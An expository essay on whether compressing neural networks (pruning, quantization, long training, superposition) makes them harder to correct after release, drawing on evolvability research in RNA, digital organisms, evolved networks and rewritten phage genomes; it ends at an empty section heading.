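# Does compression make trained networks harder to correct after deployment?

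## What compression and correction mean, and why they might conflict

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by tables of weights in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every word that could come next. The weights start at random values and are set by training, which measures how far the network's output on each example is from the right answer (a number called the loss) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After training on trillions of words, the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, including using grammar, doing arithmetic, recalling facts and refusing certain requests.

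Developers compress a trained network because a smaller one costs less to run. They correct it when the world changes or when the model turns out to do something it should not. Correction after release is routine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers updating released models through repeated further training, since training from scratch would take weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Whether compression makes such corrections harder depends a good deal on what "compression" and "correction" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

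### Shrinking, long training and superposition

In the widest sense, compression is any process that reduces a network's spare capacity. Three quite different processes fit that definition.

The most familiar kind of compression shrinks a finished network. Pruning sets some of its weights to zero, and the share set to zero is the network's sparsity. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 possible levels. In the crudest versions, which *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes, pruning drops the weights closest to zero and quantization rounds each weight to the nearest level. Distillation instead trains one network (the student), usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

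These methods differ greatly in how much of a model's ability they remove. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model. Storing the weights in 4 bits each kept over 99% of the original's score on knowledge questions. Pruning half the weights with a common method kept 84% of the knowledge score and only 40% of the score on multi-step reasoning.

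Long training is a form of compression because a fixed number of weights has to account for more text. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In 2022 the developers of a model named Chinchilla calculated that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of a given training budget. Developers now go far past that because a small model trained on a great deal of text is cheaper to run than a large one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,900 tokens per weight for Llama-3 8B. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) checked the figures for 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. Among models of the ordinary design, in which every weight takes part in every computation, the median was 1,040 tokens per weight for models with 1 to 10 billion weights, about 6,800 for smaller models, and 210 for models with 10 to 100 billion. The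 ratio doesn't measure how much of a network's spare capacity such training uses up, because additional text may contain little new information. For example, a network may learn very little about football from its thousandth match report.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest picture, each feature is a direction in the list of numbers that passes between layers. A list of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third has to overlap with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this overlap in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks on artificial data. For three equally important features that seldom occur, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, formed by three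 arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart.

The overlap between any two of these arrows (their dot product) is −1/2. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that a feature gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, itself included. For the triangle, that gives 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or two thirds of a dimension each. When only one feature is present, the overlaps do no harm because the network sets negative readings to zero. When two occur together, each reads 1 − 1/2, half its proper strength. This effect, called interference, is why the arrangement helps only with features that rarely occur together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things,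 but such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own.

Shrinking, long training and superposition need not go together. A 4-bit copy of a lightly trained model has shrunk but may still have many idle weights, while Llama-3 8B was trained on 1,900 tokens per weight and has kept all its weights. Being compressed also differs from being small. Corti, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation*, pruned image classifiers and then adapted them to corrupted pictures. The adaptation collapsed earlier in the pruned networks than in comparable networks that had started out small, so at least some of the harm came from pruning rather than size.

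### How to correct a network, and how to tell whether it worked

A correction is any deliberate change to a trained network's behaviour. The default method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can change every weight, but variants such as LoRA save computing resources by training only a small set of added weights and freezing the rest. Knowledge editing is a small, targeted weight change meant to replace one fact without affecting others. Unlearning is the removal of the influence of chosen data or knowledge, such as private records or instructions for making a weapon. These categories overlap, since developers often unlearn by fine-tuning.

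A model whose training text ends in 2021 would give the capital of Kazakhstan as Nur-Sultan, but the city went back to the name Astana in 2022. If someone edits the model to correct this, they then need to check whether the edit worked.

The first check on a correction is what editing researchers call reliability, which *ROSE* (2026) defines as the share of edits for which the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used in the edit. A model can pass this check by memorizing a string of words, so the next check is whether the correction generalizes to rephrasings, such as a question about Kazakhstan's seat of government. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) also tests portability, which is whether the model gets the consequences of the correction right. For example, an edited model should place a new ambassador to Kazakhstan in Astana.

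Side effects are changes to behaviour that the correction was meant to leave alone. For example, an unrelated correction should not stop a model from naming Tashkent as the capital of Uzbekistan. Locality measures this as the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model gives the same answer as before the edit. It doesn't measure whether those answers are correct, so a pruned model that could no longer do arithmetic would score perfectly on arithmetic prompts if it gave the same wrong answers after the edit. A fair comparison between a compressed network and its original therefore has to report how accurate each was before the edit.

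A correction may also not survive later training. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited language models, fine-tuned them on something else and counted the edits that survived, across 254 combinations of model, data and method. In one of these, an editing method inserted 1,000 facts into Llama 2 with 93% success. After LoRA fine-tuning on unrelated common-sense reasoning questions, the success rate was 50%. Larger models generally retained their edits better. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts are also easier to lose than facts from the original training. It suggests this is because an edit sits in the one layer where the editor put it, while ordinary knowledge spreads over several.

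"Harder to correct" can mean three different failures. The network may not learn the new answer within a reasonable amount of training. It may learn the answer but get worse at other things, which shows up as poor locality or as forgetting, the unwanted loss of earlier abilities. Or it may learn the answer without this damage but later return to the old one.

A developer can often trade one failure for another by training longer. A network whose behavior barely changes after a hundred steps of corrective training may change as intended after a thousand, but get worse at arithmetic. The same network would seem hard to correct in an experiment that stopped at a hundred steps, and easy to damage in one that continued until the correction worked. Much of the apparent disagreement about compressed networks could come from differences in when training stops alone.

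### The hypothesis and its rival

The worry about compression is an argument with two premises:

1. Spare capacity lets one part of a network change without disturbing the others.
2. Compression uses up spare capacity.

Therefore compressed networks resist safe correction. The word "safe" matters, because the conclusion allows that a compressed network may move easily. It predicts that something else will move with it. (Biologists have a related debate about whether redundancy in a genome helps or hinders evolution.)

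*PLATE* (Cosentino, 2026) states the premise about spare capacity exactly. A layer multiplies an incoming list of numbers, h, by its table of weights, W, and a correction adds some change ΔW to that table. If ΔW·h = 0 for every h that the old inputs produce, the layer's output on those inputs stays the same, and if this holds in every layer, the network forgets nothing. Such a change exists only if the old inputs leave some direction unused. The triangle of three features leaves no direction unused, because any two of the arrows span the plane, so changing the response to one feature must change the response to at least one other.

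Real corrections meet the condition only approximately, and Cosentino shows that the worst-case increase in the old loss then has a lower bound. Let ρ be the size of the change to the weights, and ε the largest shift in the old outputs that a change of size 1 can cause within the permitted directions. Under an assumption about how the loss curves around the trained weights, some permitted change of size ρ raises the old loss by at least roughly c·ρ²·ε², where c is a constant that depends on the network. Halving ε cuts this bound to a quarter, and the bound disappears only when ε is zero.

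PLATE is a fine-tuning method built on this idea. It confines training to input directions that the network seems to hardly use, and to neurons that nearly duplicate others. Cosentino tried it on two pruned copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights. One copy was pruned by 20% and the other by 30%, and both were trained on Middle English. Their perplexity on the new text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, fell by 47 to 55%. But perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose more sharply in the copy pruned by 30%. This fits the hypothesis, which predicts that a more compressed network will learn new material about as well but lose more of its existing abilities.

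This is weak evidence, though, because PLATE depends on redundancy by design, so pruning may handicap it more than it would handicap ordinary fine-tuning. Another of Cosentino's experiments narrows what "spare capacity" can mean, since little-used input directions seem to protect old abilities and duplicate neurons seem to add very little protection. The model kept its old abilities about equally well when he replaced the duplicate neurons with randomly chosen ones, but its predictions on old text drifted two to three times as far when he replaced the little-used input directions with random ones.

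The other premise seems safe and follows automatically from the wide definition of compression, but a given procedure may not meet that definition. Rounding weights to 4 bits might leave as many unused directions as before. Heavy pruning might remove abilities along with the capacity that held them, as the collapse in reasoning scores in von Rad's experiment suggests, and a network with fewer abilities has fewer to protect.

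The rival argument is that networks are hard to correct when each behaviour is spread across many weights, so sparsity should help. When fewer weights are active, each behaviour depends on fewer of them. A developer then has fewer places to search for the source of a bad behaviour and fewer to change, and the change has less around it to disturb. Barez and colleagues describe research that enforces sparsity during training for a similar reason, because limiting how many neurons can help process an input also limits how many can jointly support any one feature, which makes the network easier to decompose.

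The pruned image classifiers tested by Corti and colleagues give the rival view some support. When given correct labels for the corrupted pictures, the pruned networks still adapted to high accuracy. They fell behind when they had to adapt without labels, a loss that Corti and colleagues call silent because accuracy on the original kind of picture does not reveal it. Adapting without labels means training the network on its own predictions, for example by making them more confident. Pruning can push those predictions towards an even spread over all the classes, which leaves almost nothing to learn from, or leave them confident and wrong, so that training pushes the weights the wrong way. A developer who corrects a deployed model normally supplies the right answers, so the test with labels is closer to that situation. However, that test shows whether the network can adapt, not what else the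 correction might break.

The two arguments differ over how a pruned network uses its remaining weights. If pruning packs the same abilities into fewer weights, each weight serves more purposes and the hypothesis should hold. The rival argument should hold if pruning discards abilities or separates them. Sparsity alone doesn't show which has happened, because two equally sparse networks may share their remaining weights among abilities quite differently. A network trained under a limit on its connections can learn to divide its work among them, but a network pruned after training needs further training to do so.

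### Why values are the hard case

Value editing, which aims to change what a model prefers, refuses or pursues, is the kind of correction that matters most for safety. A wrong preference can affect any conversation and any task the model carries out on its own, whereas a factual error such as the wrong capital for Kazakhstan affects answers about that country. If developers discover a wrong preference only after release, they need to be able to change it without damaging the model's other behavior.

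Values may also be harder to find and change than facts. Researchers have found a single direction in a model's internal activity that they can adjust to make the model refuse more or less, but Barez and colleagues caution that refusal may be represented in a complicated way across many layers and components, and the known direction may be only part of this. Changes to values are also harder to check. A tester can check a fact by looking for a short answer such as "Astana", but measuring a model's willingness to deceive takes many tests in many settings, and the tester may still miss the setting that matters.

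Most experiments still correct facts or skills, because these are easy to score, but their results may not apply to values. *ACE-Compression* (2026) found that pruned and quantized language models keep broad knowledge better than they keep social understanding or a stable persona. Von Rad and colleagues found that good test scores do not predict whether a compressed model has kept its safety and fairness. Both studies concern the effects of compression alone, not how easily compressed models can be corrected. Still, if compression affects facts and values differently, there is little reason to assume that they will be equally easy to correct afterwards.

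## Robustness, modularity and evolvability in RNA, digital organisms and evolved networks

Biologists have long argued about whether spare capacity helps or hinders change. Many mutations (random changes to a genome) have no visible effect. The mutational robustness of an organism or molecule is the share of mutations that leave its traits unchanged, and its evolvability is its capacity to produce useful heritable variation. High robustness seems at first to limit evolvability, because if nine in ten mutations change nothing, natural selection can act only on the effects of the tenth.

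Robustness is a kind of spare capacity, which compression reduces. If spare capacity helps organisms evolve, removing it from a network might well make the network harder to correct. If it only preserves existing traits, a compressed network might be easier to change.

### Neutral networks in RNA

RNA is a chain of chemical units of four types. The chain folds back on itself where units pair up, and a computer can predict the resulting shape from the sequence. This makes RNA a convenient small model of how a genotype (the inherited information, here the sequence) produces a phenotype (the trait, here the shape). A chain of n units has 4ⁿ possible sequences but only about 1.8ⁿ possible shapes. For 30 units, that is about a billion billion sequences and 45 million shapes, or an average of about 25 billion sequences per shape.

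Each unit can mutate into any of three others, so a sequence of 30 units has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one mutation. A neighbour that folds into the same shape is neutral. Neutral neighbours form a neutral network, which a molecule can cross one mutation at a time without changing shape.

Wagner (2007) resolved the paradox in *Robustness and evolvability* by measuring both properties separately for sequences and for shapes. A sequence's robustness is the share of its neighbours that fold into the same shape, and its evolvability is the number of different shapes among the rest. A shape's robustness is the average robustness of all the sequences that fold into it, and its evolvability is the number of different new shapes among all those sequences' neighbours. More robust sequences were less evolvable (a rank correlation of −0.64 across 75,000 sequences), but more robust shapes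 were more evolvable (+0.55 across 25,000 shapes).

An imaginary molecule of six units shows how both can be true. Each sequence has 18 neighbours. Shape X depends only on the first four units, and shape Y only on the first five. For any one sequence, the neighbours with altered shapes all differ in shape from one another.

| | Shape X (robust) | Shape Y (fragile) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that fold into it | 16 | 4 |
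| Neutral neighbours of each sequence | 6 | 3 |
| New shapes next to one sequence | 12 | 15 |
| New shapes next to the whole network, if 60% of them differ from one another | 115 | 36 |
| New shapes next to the whole network, if every sequence has the same ones nearby | 12 | 15 |

A single X sequence has fewer new shapes within reach than a single Y sequence, but X has four times as many sequences. Whether that helps depends on how many shapes their neighbourhoods share. The 60% is the median Wagner found when he compared the neighbourhoods of 100 sequences for each shape. Real neutral networks also differ far more in size than in robustness. In his sample, the frequency of shapes varied 1,600-fold, while the robustness of sequences varied only 37-fold. A robust shape therefore gains much more variety from having so many sequences than it loses around each one.

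Part of the +0.55 comes from the method. The networks were too large to search completely, so Wagner counted the new shapes around 100 sequences and multiplied that count by how common the original shape was. Since common shapes tend to be robust, this favors robust shapes. His simulation of evolving populations avoids this problem. He took one common shape and one rare one, and started 20 populations of 500 identical sequences for each. Every sequence mutated once per generation, and mutants that kept the shape replaced those that lost it. After 10 generations, the populations with the common shape had on average 2,118 different new shapes within one mutation, compared with 874 for the rare shape, because they had lost fewer mutants and so spread further.

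The result holds, though more weakly, under the more realistic assumption that some mutations happen more often than others. In *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*, Partha and Raman (2014) found that the correlation for shapes fell from 0.68 when all mutations were equally likely to 0.49 when their odds were typical of real genomes.

Two RNA sequences can also fold into the same shape without any neutral path between them. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, folded all 16.8 million sequences of length 12 and found that the sequences for 57 shapes formed 645 separate neutral networks. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016) explain one cause in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*. Turning a C–G pair into a G–C pair takes two mutations, and the molecule loses the pair after the first.

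### Robust and fragile digital organisms

Counting new shapes does not show whether any of them is useful. Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, measured adaptation itself. They used Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs that perform certain logical operations gain an advantage.

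To get programs of differing robustness, Elena and Sanjuán evolved 180 lineages from one ancestor under nine combinations of mutation rate and population size. High mutation rates favour robustness, an effect called "survival of the flattest". Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006) explain in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* that when a population is on a high but steep fitness peak, most of its mutated offspring are much less fit, so a population on a lower, flatter peak can outcompete it. Elena and Sanjuán kept the 62 lineages in which the most common program could, by the end, perform all four of the operations that Avida rewarded.

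They then moved the most robust and the most fragile program into an environment that rewarded four more operations. In the old environment, 57% of mutations harmed the robust program and 40% were neutral, compared with 89% and 10% for the fragile one. Each program founded 50 lineages. At a rate of 0.3 mutations per genome, the fragile program's descendants adapted better for the first 500 updates (Avida's unit of time), but then the robust program's descendants overtook them. At a tenth of that rate, the robust program's descendants took about 6,500 updates to overtake the others.

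The slow start is surprising because beneficial mutations were about six times as common in the robust program (3.3% against 0.5%). Elena and Sanjuán suggest harmful mutations explain the slow start, since they do less damage in a robust program and selection therefore removes them more slowly. Avida's programs also reproduce asexually, so a beneficial mutation that arises alongside harmful ones can't separate from them.

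Results were less clear in a world with 77 rewarded operations. Even after 50,000 updates, the robust program's descendants led only at the higher mutation rates. When Elena and Sanjuán ran one lineage from each of the 62 programs, the correlation between robustness and adaptation in the simpler world settled between about 0.10 and 0.17. In the complex world, it was negative throughout at the lowest and highest mutation rates. All of these effects are weak. With 62 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The clearer contrast comes from just two programs, which had evolved at different mutation rates and may have differed in more than robustness.

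A study of a real virus provides some support. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) found that genetic robustness made laboratory populations better at evolving heat tolerance.

Later theoretical work is less favourable. Greenbury and colleagues compared three models of how molecules fold or assemble with random models that had the same number of sequences per shape. In the realistic models, similar sequences shared a shape far more often than they would by chance, which is necessary for large neutral networks to form. But adjacent sequences on a network also tended to mutate into the same new shapes, so a population crossing the network keeps producing shapes it has already produced. This is a mild version of the last row of the table, where the robust shape loses its advantage.

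*Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored* (2017) examined large numbers of random maps from genotypes to phenotypes. Within a map, the more robust phenotypes were usually the more evolvable, as Wagner's argument predicts. But maps with higher average robustness had lower average evolvability. This comparison across maps seems closer to compression in the sense of shrinking a network, because pruning and quantization change which weight settings are possible. If the parallel holds, a network with less slack would be easier to change, contrary to the main hypothesis.

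### Modules, and a cost on connections

The arrangement of a system's parts may matter as much as the amount of slack. In a modular system, parts interact strongly within each module and weakly between modules, so changing one module should have little effect on the others.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks in simulation to find out what makes modules appear. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) recount the results in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*. Under a fixed goal, no modules evolved, and systems that started modular quickly lost their modules. When the goal kept switching between tasks built from the same subtasks, modules appeared and evolution sped up. Goals that varied at random produced no modules and sped up evolution less.

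*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that this effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. Hintze and Adami (2007), in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, found that simulated metabolisms were less modular in a randomly changing environment than in a constant one. When the availability of raw materials varied, the simulated cells evolved extra pathways to make these materials themselves, and those pathways connected the main ones to each other.

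Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules without changing the goal. Their networks had eight inputs, which acted as a tiny retina, and had to report whether a pattern of interest was present on both the left and the right half. In 50 runs, selection favoured accuracy alone. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared connection lengths, although this cost affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations.

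In separate runs, they took networks that answered perfectly and switched the task so that a pattern on either side was enough. They also tried the reverse switch.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers on the 256 possible inputs (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
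| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" (median) | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" (median) | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score measures how far the number of connections inside modules exceeds what a random network would have.

Networks that evolved under a penalty on connections had fewer nodes and connections, so they were compressed in a sense close to shrinking. They also adapted about 20 times as fast as networks that evolved without the penalty. Of these simulations, this one most supports the rival argument that sparsity makes correction easier.

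The experiment favoured modular networks, though, because the new task needed the same two subtasks as the old one. A network with a module for each only had to change how it combined them. Clune and colleagues also left the connection cost in place after the switch, which may account for some of the speed.

Selection also had to favour networks with fewer connections. When Clune and colleagues dropped the penalty on connections and instead made mutations that delete a connection ten times as likely as mutations that add one, this did not reduce the number of connections or increase the number of modules. Pruning a trained network differs from both procedures because the developer removes connections after training has already established how work is divided within the network.

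*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* finds that sparseness in simulated gene networks amplifies modularity that arises for other reasons. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, find that mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength seldom lead to sparse or modular networks. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though not at random, so it may not produce modules on its own.

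Modularity does not always speed up adaptation. Lorenz and colleagues describe a mathematical model in which it helps when a single trait is badly adapted but can slow adaptation when all traits are equally far from their best values. A developer who wants to fix one fault in an otherwise acceptable network is in the first situation. Modularity may be no use to someone adapting the whole network to a new purpose.

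### Duplicate parts and overlapping parts

Engineers often make a system robust by adding spare copies of its parts. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, argues that this kind of robustness does little for evolvability. He thinks evolvability depends on degeneracy, where parts can substitute for one another under some conditions but do different things under others. For example, cells have two pathways for processing glucose that can substitute for each other even though their overall effects differ.

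Consider a team of four workers who cover tasks A, B, C and D, each of whom can do two of them. In a redundant team, two workers can do A or B, and the other two can do C or D. In a degenerate team, one worker can do A or B, one B or C, one C or D, and one D or A. Both teams have two workers for each task. If C needs two workers while D and A need one each, the redundant team fails because C and D together need three workers and only two can do either task. The degenerate team can meet the demand because the B–C and C–D workers both do C, the D–A worker does D, and the A–B worker does A.

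Whitacre and Bender compared redundant and degenerate proteins in simulated genomes, keeping the total amount of each protein function the same. Genomes with redundant proteins withstood mutations but could reach few new phenotypes. Genomes with degenerate proteins were highly robust and could reach many. This is probably because losing any one of several identical copies has the same effect, while losing one of several slightly different parts leaves the system in a different state depending on which part fails, and different changes are possible from each state. This also fits earlier simulations in which researchers added neutral mutations by hand and saw little effect on evolvability.

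Whitacre remarks that systems designed by people, such as operating systems and bureaucracies, are often robust but hard to adapt. Designers give each part one job and remove overlaps so they can trace causes and effects. He calls the evidence anecdotal. A trained neural network isn't designed this way, since nobody assigns jobs to its neurons and many of them respond to several unrelated things.

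Overlap between features in superposition is not necessarily degeneracy. A degenerate team copes because its members can switch to tasks that are short of workers. Features in superposition overlap only because the network has fewer dimensions than features, so they interfere with each other.

If Whitacre is right, the effect of compression depends on what it removes. Deleting exact copies should reduce a network's ability to change only a little, while deleting parts that partly overlap could reduce it a lot. Cosentino's finding that duplicate neurons add very little protection is consistent with the prediction about copies. Pruning the weights closest to zero doesn't distinguish between copies and partly overlapping parts.

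### From blind mutation to aimed correction

All of these results concern blind search, in which mutations occur whether or not they are useful and selection then acts on a population. A developer, however, has a single network and a definite aim. Fine-tuning uses the gradient to move every weight in the direction that reduces error on the corrective examples fastest.

A deployed network is one setting of the weights, so it corresponds to one of Wagner's sequences, not to a shape. For single sequences, more robustness meant less evolvability. A large neutral network helps only populations that have time to spread across it. This doesn't strictly require a large population, because Wagner found the same advantage in groups of ten with so few mutations that each group was in effect one sequence drifting for thousands of generations. But fine-tuning usually moves the weights from their current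 setting toward the new answer, without this kind of drift.

A correction also aims at one particular outcome, whereas Wagner's measure counts every new shape within reach. He ran another test that is closer to a correction. He chose two shapes at random and started with a sequence that folded into the first. He then made random mutations, keeping those that took the sequence's shape no further from the second, until the sequence folded into that target. The robustness of the starting sequence was almost uncorrelated with the number of steps (a correlation of 0.01). Rare targets took somewhat longer to reach. The typical search passed through 63 other shapes, so the starting point soon stopped mattering. However, the search could abandon the original shape at once, while a developer needs to change one behaviour and keep the rest.

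The experiments on adaptation test whether a system can learn something new, but they too provide little evidence about side effects on what it could already do. Elena and Sanjuán's new worlds still rewarded the four original operations, much as a developer might mix old examples into the corrective data, but they reported overall fitness, not whether each old operation survived. Clune and colleagues' networks were no longer rewarded for performing the old task.

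The speed advantage of economical networks may not apply to gradient training either. Blind search takes longer when there are more connections to adjust. Clune and colleagues suggest this is one reason their economical networks also became more accurate. Gradient training can adjust billions of weights in one step, so having fewer of them should matter less.

Redundancy would probably also behave differently in trained networks. Lenski and colleagues point out that spare copies of a gene can mask a beneficial mutation in one of them. A gradient step can change all the copies that affect the network's output, so masking should be less of an obstacle. But a copy that doesn't affect the output on the corrective examples gets no gradient, so it stays unchanged and might bring back the old behaviour on inputs that activate it.

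The analogy is strongest in its geometry. A neutral network is a set of genotypes connected by mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. Cosentino's condition, ΔW·h = 0, describes the same kind of freedom in a network's weights. Both systems need directions in which they can change without losing what they already do. The case for modules holds up for a similar reason, since a change confined to one module leaves the others unchanged, whether it comes from a mutation or a gradient. This applies to language models only if training gives them modules.

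None of these simulations involved compressing a finished, working system and then trying to change it. Experiments on organisms with compact genomes come closer.

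## Compact genomes that were rewritten or left to evolve

A genome can be compact because one stretch of DNA serves two functions, or because it lacks genes that related organisms carry. Biologists have rewritten the genomes of two viruses so that functions no longer share DNA, and they have removed almost half the genes of a bacterium and let it evolve.

### Overlapping functions in phage T7

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each group of three (a codon) stands for one amino acid, a building block of proteins. Several codons can stand for the same amino acid. For example, ACT, ACC, ACA and ACG all stand for threonine, so a mutation that turns one into another is silent, meaning it leaves the protein unchanged.

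Overlap takes away much of this freedom. Suppose one gene reads the letters ACTG from the A, and another reads them from the C. The first gene has the codon ACT, and the second has CTG, which codes for leucine. Changing the T to a C is silent in the first gene but replaces the second gene's leucine with proline. Changing the T to an A or a G is also silent in the first gene, but replaces the leucine with glutamine or arginine, respectively.

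Phage T7, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, has a related problem. Few of its genes overlap, but many contain the next gene's ribosome binding site, where the cell's protein-making machinery attaches. This site helps set how much of the protein the cell makes. The binding site for gene 3 lies within gene 2.8, so anyone who wants the cell to make less of protein 3 has to change DNA letters that also encode part of protein 2.8. Even changes that leave protein 2.8 the same give its gene different codons, which can affect how quickly the cell makes the protein.

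Chan, Kosuri and Endy (2005), in *Refactoring bacteriophage T7*, tried to predict how changes to the genome would affect the phage. Their computer model treated genes as separate parts, and some of its predictions were wrong. One mutant that the model predicted would outgrow the original phage grew more slowly. The team decided to make the phage more like the model and called this refactoring, after the programmers' practice of reorganizing code without changing what the program does.

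Chan and colleagues divided the original genome of 39,937 base pairs into 73 parts and gave each part its own DNA. Where two parts overlapped, they duplicated the shared stretch and used silent mutations to disable whatever was no longer needed. In gene 2.8, for instance, they disabled the binding site and start signal of gene 3 without altering protein 2.8, and put working versions of both further along. They also placed matching sequences on either side of each part so that an enzyme could cut it out.

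They then built the first 32 parts, replacing 11,515 pairs of letters with 12,179 and making over 600 changes at once. The new phage was viable, and enzymes could cut out 30 of the 32 parts. But it took 22% longer than the original to burst half the bacteria in a culture, and at 37°C it left smaller plaques, the clear spots where a phage has killed the bacteria on a plate. The experiment showed that the parts could be physically separated, but Chan and colleagues left it to later work to test whether the effects of editing them were easier to predict.

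One of the two parts that enzymes couldn't cut out contained gene 2.8. It had lost 82 letters, which Chan and colleagues put down to errors or limitations in construction. But later research found that the overlap between genes 2.8 and 3 helps coordinate the production of the two proteins. In *Evolutionary Stability of a Refactored Phage Genome*, Springman, Molineux and colleagues (2012) therefore suggest that any phages in which the genes were successfully separated may have lost out to others.

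Springman and colleagues let the rewritten phage evolve for rapid growth, in a rich broth for about 100 generations and in a sparser medium for about 1,000. It regained most of its lost fitness, although unmodified T7 that had evolved under the same conditions still grew faster. Of the 65 short sequences that Chan and colleagues had inserted or modified, 45 survived in the broth and 40 in the sparser medium. About half of the losses fell within large deletions that ordinary T7 also undergoes, so they are little evidence about the effects of refactoring. But both populations lost the DNA that separated gene 1.7 from gene 1.8 and gene 1.8 from gene 2, and returned to the original sequence there. Chan and colleagues had separated these genes by duplicating DNA, which made the separation easy to undo because evolution easily deletes repeated DNA.

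### Separating the genes of φX174

Another *E. coli* phage, φX174, has far more overlap, with 11 genes in 5,386 letters. Gene E lies entirely within gene D, and in two places three genes overlap. In *A fully decompressed synthetic bacteriophage øX174 genome assembled and archived in yeast* (2012), Jaschke, Lieberman and colleagues placed all the genes side by side without overlaps and used 22 mutations to disable the leftover start signals and binding sites.

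This added 909 letters, making the genome too long for the phage's shell. The phage becomes significantly less fit if its genome length changes by more than a few percent. Jaschke and colleagues therefore cut 916 letters from gene F, which encodes the shell's coat protein, and engineered the host bacteria to supply that protein instead. The same limit may be why the overlaps exist. Chirico (2010) argues that viruses evolved overlapping genes to make more proteins from a genome that could not get longer.

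In the first tests, the new phage seemed almost normal. When the bacteria made plenty of coat protein, its plaques averaged 4.1 mm across, compared with 4.4 mm for the original. Wright, Ruan and colleagues (2020) later took more detailed measurements in *Genome Modularization Reveals Overlapped Gene Topology Is Necessary for Efficient Viral Reproduction*. They found that the new phage replicated less well, was less stable and was worse at attaching to bacteria, and that production of 30% of its proteins was abnormal. Wright (2022), in *Molecular characterization of the model bacteriophage ΦX174*, reports that it still burst bacteria at the normal time and that its particles looked normal under an electron microscope, but that it had too little of protein B, which acts as scaffolding inside the shell, and protein C, which the phage needs to pack its DNA.

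The phage also made too much of protein A*, a shortened version of protein A. In *A computational model for bacteriophage ϕX174 gene expression*, Hill, Ingle and Wilke (2024) simulated one infected cell to look for the cause. One possible cause was the new order and spacing of the genes. Another was accidental damage to promoters and terminators, the sites where the cell starts and stops copying DNA into RNA, the first step in making a protein.

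In their first simulation, Hill and colleagues moved the genes to their new positions and kept the strengths of all the remaining control sites the same. Protein levels hardly changed. They then varied the strengths of the promoters and terminators to try to reproduce the measured levels, but no combination raised A* while lowering B and C. They conclude that the cause is probably more complicated, perhaps a combination of changes to DNA copying and to the start of protein production. Neither simulation tested accidental changes to the ribosome binding sites, so those remain a plausible part of the explanation.

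φX174 is one of the most thoroughly studied viruses, and Jaschke and colleagues planned every change to its genome. They still altered protein levels in ways that nobody has fully explained. Separating functions that share DNA can therefore have side effects of its own, even when the designer means to keep all of them.

### Does overlap slow evolution as well?

The example with threonine and leucine suggests that it should, because a mutation in an overlap has to be acceptable in both genes. *Origin, Evolution and Stability of Overlapping Genes in Viruses* describes a strong reduction in amino-acid changes, found with a mathematical model, in two of φX174's overlapping genes, B and D.

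A virus can adapt through mutations elsewhere in its genome, so slower change in two genes need not slow its adaptation overall. According to Belshaw, Pybus and Rambaut in *The evolution of genome compression and genomic novelty in RNA viruses*, an RNA virus typically has a genome of about 10,000 letters and a mutation rate of one per 10,000 letters each time it copies itself, or about one mutation per copy. This produces so many variants that the virus can probably still adapt even if many of the mutations in the overlaps are lost. Belshaw and colleagues also found that viruses with larger genomes tend to have less overlap, which fits Chirico's argument about limited space.

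Springman and colleagues came close to a direct test by evolving phage T7 both with and without some of its natural gene overlaps. But the rewritten phage started with defects to repair, so its large fitness gains don't show that separated genes adapt faster.

A designer can also write a whole new genome instead of editing one element at a time. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages* (2026) reports 16 viable phages with AI-generated genomes. Several had higher fitness than φX174, and a mixture of the new phages overcame resistance to φX174 in three strains of *E. coli*. A designer who can change every letter can pair a change in one gene with a compensating change in another. Writing a new genome is closer to training a new network than to correcting an existing one.

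### A bacterium with almost half its genes removed

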